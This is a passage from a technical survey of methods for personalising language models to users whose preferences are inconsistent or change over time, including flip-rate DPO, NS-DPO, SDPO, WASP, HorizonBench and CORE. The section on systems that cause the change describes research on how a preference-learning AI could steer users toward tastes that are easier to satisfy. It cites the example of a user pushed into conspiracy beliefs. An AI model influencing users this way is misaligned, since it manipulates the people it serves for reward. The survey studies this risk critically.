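The flip rate caps every forecast at 80%, however obvious the choice. It is suited to modelling slips, such as clicking the wrong button, while the temperature is suited to modelling hesitation between close options. Repeating some very easy comparisons would help to tell slips from hesitation, because hesitation would rarely cause errors on those.

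One recorded choice per pair can't separate p from ε. A rate of 0.77 could also come from a user with p = 0.77 who never slips. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on training classifiers with partly labelled data, proves that three informative noisy labels for an item are necessary and sufficient to identify that item's own error rates. Users seldom answer the same comparison three times, so any method that estimates a flip rate for each pair must assume something about where flips occur.

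### A flip rate that depends on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that flips depend on observable features of the two responses. Their flip rate is a logistic function of the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards the model implies, with each entered as the pair's average and absolute difference. Earlier robust versions of DPO used one fixed rate for all pairs.

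The loss is the negative logarithm of the recorded-choice probability above, with a separate flip rate ε for each pair. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. If the estimated ε for a pair is 0.5, the recorded choice has no influence on the language model. If ε is above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the response that the annotator rejected.

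The loss also reduces the influence of surprising choices. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 5% and ε is 0.2, that choice has about an eighth of the influence on training that it would have under ordinary DPO. This helps if the choice was a slip, but for a personal model it might instead be the first sign of an unusual taste or a change of mind.

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on two pooled datasets, with no individual users. In one of them, UltraFeedback, they reversed 40% of the training choices. A small language model trained with their loss still predicted 70.8% of unaltered test choices correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the best of the other robust methods.

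These reversals were much more predictable than human inconsistency is likely to be. Xu and colleagues computed a flip probability from features of each pair and reversed the choice whenever it exceeded 0.8, so a pair above that threshold would flip every time. A model that learns this rule can correct for most of the reversals, but it couldn't do the same for a person who hesitates and picks differently on different days. The estimated flip rates closely matched the simulated ones, but Xu and colleagues don't measure whether the forecasts of people's choices are calibrated.

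A personal version would also be hard to fit, because a dozen answers are too few to estimate how one user's flip rate varies with several features. Estimating this relationship from many users and adjusting only the overall flip rate for each new user might work, but Xu and colleagues don't test this.

### EXACT: attributes chosen by prompt

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) assumes that people form preferences in context, so an apparent contradiction may reflect a real difference between prompts. It describes preferences with 42 named attributes, such as Concise, Formal, Empathetic and Storyteller.

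For each of the user's reference comparisons, EXACT looks for three attributes that would explain the choice. It adds an attribute's name to the prompt and measures how much this raises the language model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It keeps the attribute that raises it most, then adds a second and a third in the same way. This takes 123 trials, while testing every set of three would take 11,480. In a check on real data, this method reached 90% to 97% of the best possible value.

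When a new prompt arrives, EXACT finds the most similar earlier prompt and reuses its three attributes. For a question about a Python error, it might reuse "Direct, Concise, Analytic" from an earlier programming question. The user can read these attributes, which is an advantage over a list of hidden numbers.

Yu and colleagues tested this with three language models on PRISM and on human annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

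| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| User's earlier choices in the prompt | 54.8–59.3% | 54.0–63.6% |
| Reward model fitted to each user | 49.6–58.9% | 54.2–60.8% |
| Drift (weights on attributes, the same for every prompt) | 56.2–61.3% | 55.6–58.7% |
| EXACT | 65.9–66.6% | 60.3–66.0% |

On the summaries, Yu and colleagues also replaced the retrieved attributes with a single set for each user, the one that scored highest on that user's training data. Accuracy fell by six to nine points.

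EXACT's results warrant caution because each test used three samples of ten users, and on PRISM a user had only about four target comparisons. Chance alone should make accuracy vary by about seven points between samples of that size, so it is hard to explain why the reported standard deviations are one point or less. Yu and colleagues also split each user's comparisons at random, so reference and target comparisons may share a prompt, as with FSPO's result on PRISM. If they do, we would learn little from the test about how preferences carry over to related topics.

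The attributes are weak evidence that tastes differ by topic. In one case study, EXACT retrieved only two earlier prompts for ten test prompts. The two had different attributes, and Yu and colleagues conclude that this user's preferences vary with context. But EXACT infers each set of attributes from a single choice by the user, and there are thousands of possible sets, so two sets would usually differ even if the user's taste never changed. In another example, a user prefers the longer summary of one post and the shorter summary of another, though both posts are about personal relationships. A better test of whether context matters would be to compare retrieving the most similar earlier prompt with picking one at random.

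EXACT's theory doesn't settle the question either. Its main theorem compares pooling with retrieval when a user's prompts form separate topics, and shows that the pooled average stays biased however many prompts there are. But the theorem is about estimating the centre of each topic's prompt embeddings, not the user's preferences within the topic.

Turning EXACT's scores into probabilities would require a value for β, the constant by which its formula multiplies the difference in log-probability before applying the logistic function. With one of the language models, the selected attributes raised the log-probability of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one by 30.3 on average. A difference of 30.3 gives a probability of 58% if β is 0.01, 95% if it is 0.1 and practically 100% if it is 1. Yu and colleagues don't need β for accuracy and don't estimate it. Estimating it would require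 held-out comparisons, because EXACT picks the attributes that make this difference as large as possible.

### Brevity for code, detail for health

Suppose a user wants brief answers about code and detailed ones about health. They make five comparisons on each topic and pick the short answer four times for code and once for health. Across both topics, they pick the short answer five times out of ten, as we would expect if they chose at random. A model that ignores the topic therefore predicts a 50% chance that they will pick the short answer in any new comparison.

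Splitting the answers by topic reveals the pattern but leaves only five answers for each forecast. Four of the five code choices were short, as in the first section's example, so the forecast of a short choice is again 71% for code. For health it is 29%. The split forecasts are more useful but less certain, since the 95% interval for the code rate is 0.60 wide, compared with 0.53 for the pooled rate.

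The split isn't worth it for every user. Suppose the true rates are ½ + δ for code and ½ − δ for health, and the model uses the raw frequencies. With five answers on each topic, the expected squared error of the forecast is

pooled: δ² + (¼ − δ²)/10

split: (¼ − δ²)/5

Pooling the two topics adds a squared bias of δ², where δ is half the difference between their rates, while splitting them doubles the variance. Splitting is more accurate when δ exceeds about 0.15, which is a difference of about 30 percentage points between the rates. With fifty answers on each topic, a difference of 10 points is enough. EXACT goes further than splitting in two, since it relies on one earlier comparison for each new prompt.

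Ten answers also can't reliably show that the topic matters. If the user had picked five short answers at random, the two topics would differ by at least this much 21% of the time. A model that searches many ways to divide the prompts will usually find one that seems to explain the contradictions.

Keeping both explanations open is better than choosing one. Suppose a model starts by giving equal probability to the user having one rate of short choices for everything and having a separate rate for each topic, with uniform priors on the rates. The ten answers then favour separate rates by about three to one. Averaging the two forecasts with those weights gives a 66% probability of a short choice for code, between the pooled 50% and the split 71%. As answers accumulate, the forecast moves towards that of whichever explanation fits better.

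A pair-dependent flip rate could misdescribe the same user. Suppose that, in the long run, the user chooses the short answer 88% of the time for code and 12% of the time for health. A model could fit these rates perfectly by assuming that the user prefers short answers with p = 0.95 on both topics and that choices are flipped 8% of the time for code and 92% of the time for health. Xu and colleagues' function has no feature for topic, but length could stand in for it if answers about health tend to be longer. The forecasts of recorded choices would be right, but the system would treat the user's choices about health as mistakes and keep giving short answers.

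Other users can supply some of the missing data for each topic. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* tests this with simulated students whose preferred teaching style depends on the question. For each question, the system uses the student's choices so far and earlier students' sessions to pick two of six styles. The paper measures regret, which is how far the two answers fall short of the one that would suit the student best. On new students and topics, the system removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret of randomly chosen pairs. The same approach could give a model a starting estimate of how much tastes usually differ between code and health, though real users may differ in less regular ways than simulated students.

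## Non-stationary preference optimisation: giving recent answers more weight

T-POP and EXACT ignore when a user made each choice, so neither has a mechanism for tracking changes in taste. The usual remedy is to give older answers less weight. In simulations, this discounting recovers changed preferences that ordinary training misses, but it also limits how certain a model can become about a user whose preferences stay the same. A few answers are often not enough to distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency, whatever the discount.

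### A reward that depends on time

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to preferences that move. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), uses the Bradley–Terry model but lets each response's score, r(a, t), depend on the time t. Fitting a separate reward for every date would take far too many choices. NS-DPO therefore fits only the reward at the current time T, by minimising

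−Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) · ln σ(r(a_i, T) − r(b_i, T))

Here a_i is the response chosen in comparison i, b_i is the rejected one, and t_i is the time of the choice. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a choice from the latest time step has full weight and one from 14 steps earlier has about half. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

The discount applies to each time step, and a step can contain any number of comparisons. In one of the main experiments, 10,000 comparisons cover 100 steps, so with a γ of 0.95 the weights add up to about 2,000. If the same γ were applied to each successive comparison by a single user, the weights would add up to at most 20.

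### What the guarantee assumes

Son and colleagues don't assume anything about when preferences change or in which direction. They only limit the total distance that the true weights θ travel:

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T

The weights can use up this budget B_T in one jump or in many small steps.

The error in the fitted weights then has two parts. The learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy answers, and the tracking error comes from answers that people gave under earlier preferences. A smaller γ reduces the tracking error but makes the learning error worse. To balance the two, Son and colleagues set

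γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT))

where d is the number of weights. In their synthetic test, eight weights travel a total distance of about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives a γ of about 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered there, since accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97.

The theorem bounds the regret, which is how far the average reward of the trained model's responses falls short of the best achievable at time T. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

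d · √B_T / n^(1/4)

Standard results without drift have n^(1/2) in the denominator, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, compared with sixteen times as many under drift. The bound under drift shrinks only if the total movement B_T grows more slowly than n^(1/2), so it never shrinks for someone whose tastes move at a constant pace.

The theorem covers a simple class of models, and it requires a known B_T and some comparisons in every time step. These conditions are awkward for a personal model because nobody knows in advance how far a user's tastes will move, and the user may be away for a month. The guarantee also applies to the quality of the responses, not the accuracy of the probabilities.

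### Simulated drift in whole populations

All the drift in the experiments is simulated, and it is collective because the datasets do not distinguish individual users. In one dataset, preferences move gradually from those of American survey respondents to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. In another, one reward model labels the earlier comparisons and a different one labels the later ones. In the third, the preference shifts from helpful responses to safe ones. The experiments therefore do not test for drift within individuals, which the kidney allocation study looked for.

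On the survey data, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of choices correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. NS-DPO's lead grew to as much as 20 percentage points when a sudden switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When there was no drift, NS-DPO did as well as DPO. This is useful because developers often won't know whether preferences have changed. However, on the third dataset Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the switch, which would be unknown for real users.

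They report only accuracy, and discounting can give high accuracy with poor probabilities. Suppose the second reward model takes over at step 81 of 100, and every earlier label is the opposite of what it would have chosen. Only a fifth of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but at γ = 0.95 they have about 65% of the total weight. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives about a 65% probability to the response the new reward model prefers. It gets every prediction right, but it is badly underconfident because the new reward model always prefers that response. Ordinary DPO would give that response a 20% probability and get every prediction wrong.

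### The trade-off for one user

With a discount factor of 0.9 per comparison, a user's answer loses half its weight after about seven later ones. The total weight of that user's answers is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10.

Suppose the user has made 500 choices and picked the concise response 70% of the time. The discounted record is worth about seven concise choices and three long ones. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for the user's rate of choosing the concise response runs from 0.39 to 0.89. Weighting all 500 choices equally would give an interval from 0.66 to 0.74. Another 500 choices wouldn't narrow the discounted interval, because discounting removes old evidence as fast as new choices add to it. For the same reason, the forecast for a user who always picks the concise response can never exceed 11/12, or about 92%.

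This interval is somewhat too wide if the user is steady. The weights decline slowly, so the discounted average draws on many answers and varies only as much as an ordinary average of 19 answers. Treating it as an average of ten leaves some allowance for change.

The table compares four discounts. The last column gives the average forecast, without a prior, for a user who chose the concise response 88% of the time for 100 choices, then 12% of the time for the next 20.

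| Discount per comparison | Later answers before the weight halves | Maximum total weight | Typical forecast error, steady user at 70%, after 120 answers | Forecast 20 answers after the switch (true rate 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 15 points | 13% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 11 points | 21% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 7 points | 39% |
| 1 (no discount) | never | no limit | 4 points | 75% |

For the steady user, a discount of 0.9 raises the expected Brier score only from about 0.21 to 0.22, while for the user who switched, leaving out the discount raises it from about 0.12 to 0.51. A mild discount therefore seems a sensible precaution when the history is long. With only ten answers, it still loses a steady user less than one answer's worth of precision, but working out whether anything has changed is a more basic problem.

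### Change or noise?

Suppose a user makes five similar choices between response styles A and B, in the order AAABB. One explanation is a steady user who chooses A 60% of the time. The probability of this sequence is then

0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.035

Another explanation is a user who picks their preferred style 90% of the time, and whose preference changed from A to B after the third choice. The probability is then

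0.9⁵ = 0.59

The second explanation fits the sequence 17 times better, but it requires the user to have changed at exactly that point, which is unlikely in advance. If such a change has a prior probability of 0.02, about a fiftieth of that of a steady user, the steady user is still about three times as probable. The forecast probability that the next choice is A is 60% if the user is steady and 10% if the user has switched. Averaging these forecasts, weighted by the probability of each explanation, gives 47%.

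This result depends on the prior. If a switch at that point had a prior probability of 0.1, it would be the more likely explanation, by almost two to one. Five answers are too few to show how often a person changes their mind, so the prior has to come from other users with long histories.

The evidence becomes much stronger with longer runs. For ten As followed by ten Bs, the natural alternative to a switch is a steady user who picks each style half the time. The switch fits this sequence about 127,000 times better, and the odds still favour it by about 2,500 to 1 after including the prior of 0.02. Under the switch, the forecast for another A is 10%. A discount of 0.9 with a uniform prior gives 30%, because it fades the old answers at the same rate however clear the break is.

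Real sequences will rarely be this tidy. If users pick their preferred style only 80% of the time, as the small retest with chatbot answers suggested they might, each answer provides, on average, about half as much evidence for a switch. It would then take about ten answers on each side of the switch just to offset the prior.

Choices can also change when the underlying preference doesn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers users who are still finding out what they like, such as someone new to a film service. Their early choices are poor evidence because they are experimenting, so discounting older choices helps at first. But once they know what they like, a constant discount continues to reduce the weight of good evidence.

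### Learning from what the user says next

A user's reply can reveal more than their choice between two responses does. "Too long" identifies the problem, and "I used to want summaries, but now I need the details" shows that their preference has changed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on such replies using self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO).

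After the user replies, SDPO puts the reply into the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the model's previous response. The learning signal for token y_i is

ln [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

where x is the conversation up to that response and o is the user's reply. If the user asks for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to use them in future. There is no explicit discount. New replies can override old ones because each update changes the current model.

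Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation by having another language model simulate users and judge the results. Each simulated user had a fixed preference, such as for concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. After 50 interactions, the trained model's responses beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. In a separate test, the user's preference switched to the opposite after 250 interactions, and SDPO quickly reversed what the model had learned.

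This test shows that SDPO can unlearn a preference, but not that it can distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. The simulated user follows one written profile until the switch and the opposite profile afterwards, so every new complaint is good evidence of a lasting change. A real user might ask for a short answer once because they are in a hurry. In a small set of examples, SDPO mostly ignored replies unrelated to the previous response, but a hurried user's request is related to that response, so these examples do not show how SDPO would handle it.

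Kleine Buening and colleagues report win rates but not calibration.

### WASP: updating when predictions get worse

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, store each user's preferences in a state of fixed size. A separate network reads the latest batch of interactions, updates the state and converts it into a small set of extra weights for the language model. Before each update, WASP mixes the old state Z_(t−1) with a starting state Z⁽⁰⁾ shared by all users:

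(1 − Λ)Z⁽⁰⁾ + ΛZ_(t−1)

The gate Λ controls how much of the old state survives. Training sets its values, whereas NS-DPO's developers have to choose the discount.

WASP also has a rule for when to update. It measures surprise, u_t, by how much worse the personalised model predicts the new interactions than the unpersonalised one does, after normalisation. The surprise accumulates as

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + u_t)

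and WASP updates the state when S_t reaches a threshold. This has the same form as the cumulative sum test, a standard method for detecting changes in industrial processes. One odd interaction needn't trigger an update, because ordinary ones can bring the total back down.

The rule could still confuse an inconsistent user with one who has changed. If a model is overconfident about someone who often contradicts themselves, it will keep making worse predictions than the unpersonalised model, and the surprise will build up. In the experiments, a lower threshold gave slightly better results on all four measures of text quality. The rule therefore mainly saved computation, and there is no sign that it protected the state from noise.

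Xie and colleagues tested WASP on real people's product reviews and scientific abstracts, taken in chronological order. Updating the state slightly increased the overlap between generated and actual texts. On reviews, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, rose from 0.329 to 0.336. The updated version had also been given more of each person's writing, so the improvement is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

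A test with synthetic users separates these explanations. Each user either likes or dislikes each of four film genres, and first rates two films from each genre. A second batch of ratings reverses some of these preferences, confirms others and leaves out the rest. The table shows how often each method then correctly predicted the user's opinion of new films.

| Method | Reversed preferences | Confirmed preferences | Preferences left out of the second batch |
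|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised model | 51.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 50.3% | 59.9% | 55.2% |
| WASP without updates | 1.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| WASP with updates | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

WASP can evidently revise one preference without losing the others, which a discount on all old answers cannot do so cleanly. But the synthetic users never make mistakes. Two dislikes after two likes always mean a reversal, and WASP trained on 96,000 such histories. With the assumptions used above for AAABB, the same four ratings from a real person would favour someone who likes half the films in the genre over someone who had switched, by nearly five to one. A model with WASP's training would probably be far too sure of the switch. (The next section covers tests of whether language models notice a change in conversation.)

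### When the system causes the change

Giving recent answers more weight assumes that the latest preferences are the ones to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system can influence the preferences it learns. A system rewarded in training for satisfying whatever people want at each moment may learn to make them want things that are easier to provide.

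In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. Over more than two steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns the highest total reward, even though the original Bob never wanted to see any.

Holding on to a user's initial preferences can also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot continues to serve those preferences, it may encourage thoughts that the user would otherwise have come to question. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

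Son and colleagues discuss this work and point out that NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset before deployment. That is a reasonable reply for a single round of training, because the model can't influence choices people have already made. It is less convincing if a developer retrains every month on choices by people who have been using the previous model. Any influence from that model then enters the data, and the discount gives the most weight to the answers most affected. The concern applies more directly to SDPO, which can learn continuously during deployment. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, though their main worry is that users will manipulate the model.

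Good calibration doesn't solve this problem and could hide it. Suppose a system pushes a user from choosing concise answers 60% of the time to choosing them 95% of the time. The best possible Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.05, because the user has become easier to predict. Training a system to improve its score on users it can influence would therefore reward making them more predictable. This incentive disappears if the forecast has no effect on what the user sees, but personal models are built largely to shape what the user sees.

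The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI's aims should change to match what a person wants now, rather than stay fixed on what they wanted during training. This approach respects people's freedom to change their minds, but it doesn't deal with changes in preferences that the AI itself has caused.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable, so developers should measure and limit it. They want preferences to change only in ways that people endorse on reflection, with safeguards against manipulation. They also review evidence that asking people to choose can change their preferences. People often come to value the option they chose more highly, especially if their initial preference was weak. A user's later answers may therefore agree with the first partly because giving the first answer changed the user's preference, and a model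 that treats the answers as independent evidence will be overconfident.

Limiting a system's influence requires estimating what the user would have preferred without it. One way to do this would be to give a random group of users an unpersonalised model for a few months and compare how their answers change with how other users' answers change.

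## HorizonBench: noticing that a preference has changed

Discounting old comparisons helps only once the user has made new choices, but a conversation can give evidence of a change sooner. Someone who mentions becoming a chief executive may now want direct advice instead of the open-ended discussions they used to enjoy, and an assistant could adjust before they ask. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this inference. Most models scored poorly, but they did almost as badly where nothing had changed, so the low scores are weaker evidence of a failure to update than they appear.

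### Simulated lives with recorded causes

Real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changed. Li and colleagues therefore decide on the changes first and generate the conversations from them. For each of 360 simulated users, the generator keeps a graph that links preferences, life events and social connections, so one event can change several preferences. For example, a new diet can affect the user's choice of restaurant and then their plans for going out.

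Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model writes an event that would explain why two to five linked preferences take clearly different values. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new values. Later conversations follow the new values and may reveal them, so the event is the only evidence of the change in some questions but not others. A full history covers six months and averages about 163,000 tokens.

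The 15% comes from a study of 160 real people over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

Some of this movement may be response instability. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving that far at random, about 18% of events would meet the same criterion. Qualifying events averaged 2.6 large moves, compared with the 2.2 expected under this explanation. This extra clustering suggests some real change, although a few erratic participants could also produce it. Participants also rated preferences linked to events that then did not happen. Those ratings would show how much people's answers move without the event, but Li and colleagues leave them out of the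 estimate.

### One question and its wrong answers

In one example, the user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks the assistant to listen and not lecture, and she responds warmly to its stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant, a heritage award and other events, her recorded preference has changed from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for a confidence boost. The model has to pick the reply that suits her best.

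| Reply | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| Three steps for the debate | The model used her current preference (correct) |
| A story about her walk to City Hall | The model used her September preference |
| Questions for reflection | The model used neither preference |
| Quick tips | The model used neither, and may have picked what suits nervous speakers in general |
| Unstructured sympathy | The model used neither, though her September request for a listener may have influenced it |

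A model fails to retrieve a preference if it doesn't find or use what the user said about it. It fails to update if it finds the old preference but misses the change. A single wrong answer doesn't show which failure occurred, because a model that picks a wrong reply at random will choose the old preference 25% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore measure the share of a model's errors that match the old preference and compare it with that 25%.

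### The scores

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, suspect that models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions about preferences correctly by spotting the odd one out. To guard against this in HorizonBench, Li and colleagues discarded every question that any of five models answered correctly without the full history, which left 4,245 of 45,006. In the remaining questions, the reply that looks best without the history is wrong, so a model that ignores the history can score below the 20% expected from random guessing.

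The 25 models, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, averaged 26.3% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 52.8%, and ten models scored below 20%. The average was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so models were usually wrong even when there was no change to notice.

On average, models chose the reply that fit the old preference in 29.2% of their errors. That is only about three more answers in every hundred than if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The excess comes almost entirely from questions generated by OpenAI's o3, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. The share was 38.2% on those questions, but 25.7% and 24.6% on questions generated by two other models. Even on the o3 questions, the reply that fits the old preference may simply be more appealing than the other wrong replies. Counting how often models choose it without seeing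 the history would test this, but Li and colleagues don't report that figure.

HorizonBench also varied the length of the history and the wording of the preferences. The shorter histories averaged about 95,000 tokens, and each preference in them was tested within two weeks of its last mention, instead of at least 30 days later.

| Condition | Accuracy, unchanged preferences | Accuracy, changed preferences | Errors that kept the old preference |
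|---|---|---|---|
| Original o3 questions | 28.9% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| Shorter history (different questions) | 31.4% | 25.7% | 47.7% |
| Preferences stated explicitly | 29.0% | 27.2% | 49.7% |
| Preferences only hinted at | 28.6% | 25.0% | 58.8% |

Shorter histories helped slightly with unchanged preferences but not with changed ones, as we would expect if they make retrieval easier but not updating. Explicit wording barely raised accuracy. Guo and colleagues, who tested only fixed preferences, found that performance dropped significantly with longer histories and more implicit wording. Oddly, explicit and implicit wording both increased the share of errors in which the model kept the old preference. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that explicit wording makes the old preference as noticeable as the new one, while implicit wording makes the new one harder to infer.

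### Taking retrieval out of the problem

Another test, on 200 questions, separates the two failures better. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. In a second version, they added a sentence in which the user states the change.

| Model and history | Correct | Old preference | Other wrong reply |
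|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, full history | 63.5% | 19.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, relevant conversations | 58.0% | 23.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, change stated | 69.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations made GPT-6 Astra more likely to choose the old preference but no more likely to choose the current one. This is the benchmark's clearest sign of a failure to update. But adding a sentence that stated the change also reduced the other wrong replies, by about a quarter for both models. That sentence names the preference and its new value, so it probably helps with retrieval too. For Gemini 4 Argon, even an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox raised accuracy by 4.6 points, though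 that may be chance.

GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the answer. It may be choosing the reply that seems best for the moment, a strategy that does poorly because of the filter.

Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it saw only the ten turns of the history that best matched the question's keywords. A conversation about a promotion or an illness has few words in common with a question about how to phrase advice, so this keyword search found the decisive event less often than a random draw would have. *TransMem* (2026) proposes storing and retrieving the change itself, as a link between the old preference and the new one. This could help, but only after a model has inferred the change from the event.

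### Human checks and missing probabilities

No person answered the full questions because each history is about as long as a 400-page book. Instead, for 60 questions, three annotators saw the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose which of the five values described the user afterwards. A majority chose the intended value for 87% of the questions, and all three did for 70%. On the questions where all three agreed, the 25 models still averaged 29.9%, so ambiguous events don't explain the low scores. In a separate check of nearly every question, annotators judged the replies and conversations realistic more than 99% of the time.

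Li and colleagues didn't measure the models' confidence. Individual annotators chose the intended value 85% of the time, which suggests that the events usually leave some doubt and that a model should seldom be nearly certain. In the paper's formal description, the model already scores each reply. Converting those scores into probabilities would make it possible to calculate a Brier score or negative log-likelihood, and to see whether a model that kept the old preference at least became less sure of it.

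In related work, *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compares models' changing beliefs over several turns with the exact Bayesian posterior. Larger models accumulated evidence better and sometimes matched the posterior, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

A calibrated model should also predict that most real events change little. In the human study, the qualifying events account for large changes in only about one in thirteen of the preferences that people thought an event might affect. HorizonBench's events are written to imply a change, so a model trained on them could revise a real user's profile too readily.

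### Commit, defer or ignore

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with this opposite error in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*. Their system, CORE, divides a user's profile into slots, such as diet or preferred answer length, and keeps a probability for each possible value. For each new remark and each slot, it estimates whether the remark is relevant, whether it is ambiguous, and how far it conflicts with the stored belief. A trained policy then updates the profile with the evidence, defers a decision because the evidence is unresolved, or ignores the remark as irrelevant or temporary.

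Only a commitment changes the stored probabilities:

new probability of v ∝ old probability of v × exp(g · Δ(v))

Here Δ(v) is the remark's support for value v, and the gate g, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the update. Suppose the profile gives 80% to short answers and 20% to long ones, and a remark supports long answers by 2 points more than short ones. The probability of long answers rises to 65% if g is 1 and to 40% if g is 0.5. If CORE defers or ignores the remark, the probability stays at 20%.

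Deferring protects the profile but can make its probabilities wrong. Five separate hints that each double the odds of long answers should together raise the probability from 20% to 89%. CORE has no lasting store for deferred evidence, so it can combine the hints only while it can still access them in the conversation. It would probably also ignore many of HorizonBench's life events, because a remark about a promotion doesn't mention a slot for conversational style.

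Zhang and colleagues trained CORE on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on simulated dialogues. Each dialogue first establishes a preference, then introduces ambiguous remarks, and finally puts pressure on the user's stated preference, for example by appealing to authority or urgency. CORE's replies respected the established preference 80.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best baseline. It wrongly added 11.3% of the ambiguous or conflicting evidence to the user's profile, compared with 31.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test where the pressure came before any preference had been established, this error rate was 20.9%, so a new user's profile is easier to corrupt.

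CORE didn't achieve this by refusing to update. When reliable evidence supported changing or keeping the existing value, the value CORE rated most probable was correct 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for fine-tuning. But this measure combines changes with confirmations, and a profile that never updated would also get the confirmations right. The paper also reports exactly the same score for CORE on a different benchmark, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled.

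A separate test covers genuine reversals. After an explicit, lasting change, CORE gave the new preference a probability of 58%, then 74% and 82% over the next two turns. If such statements are reliable, 58% is too low. When the user first mentioned the change tentatively, CORE deferred, which leaves the belief unchanged, and gave the new preference 43%. The new preference must therefore have had 43% already, so the old one can't have been firmly established.

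Zhang and colleagues plot a calibration curve, on which CORE's confidence matches its accuracy better than the baselines' does. They don't report expected calibration error, and the curve covers the values in the stored profile, not the user's next choice. In 96 comparisons, eight evaluators preferred CORE's conversations 65% of the time and the best baseline's 23% of the time, but they were judging on behalf of fictional users.

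### Penalising both errors

*HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. It proposes storing each belief about a user with its evidence, scope and status. Without such limits, a passing remark can stay in a profile for a long time. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, to imitate deployed memory systems. Under that rule, a mistaken inference remains until the user happens to contradict it.

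Fixing one error can worsen the other. *DynamicMem* (2026) compared five memory systems on 15 months of simulated activity. None of them both kept the facts that stayed true and replaced those that changed.

HorizonBench penalises over-updating only indirectly, through accuracy on unchanged preferences. To measure the error directly, some histories with unchanged preferences could include a misleading remark, such as a request for a long report for a colleague, and the possible replies could include one that treats the remark as a new preference. *AlpsBench* (2026) has a suitable scheme for memory updates, with human annotations and separate labels for retaining, adding and modifying information. Tests should also include preferences that change more than once, as in *EvoArena* (2026), which has chains of up to five updates.

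The two error rates should be reported separately, because overall accuracy depends on how common real changes are. If 15 of 100 remarks signal a lasting change, a system that never updates is right 85% of the time. In HorizonBench, by contrast, 59% of the questions are about changed preferences.

Asking for the probability of a change would be better still. If 15 of 100 remarks signal real changes, always saying 0% gives a Brier score of 0.15, and always saying 15% gives 0.13. A model that says 60% for twenty remarks, twelve of which signal real changes, and 4% for the other eighty, which include the remaining three, improves the score to 0.08. It does so by identifying likely changes, without having to treat any of them as certain.

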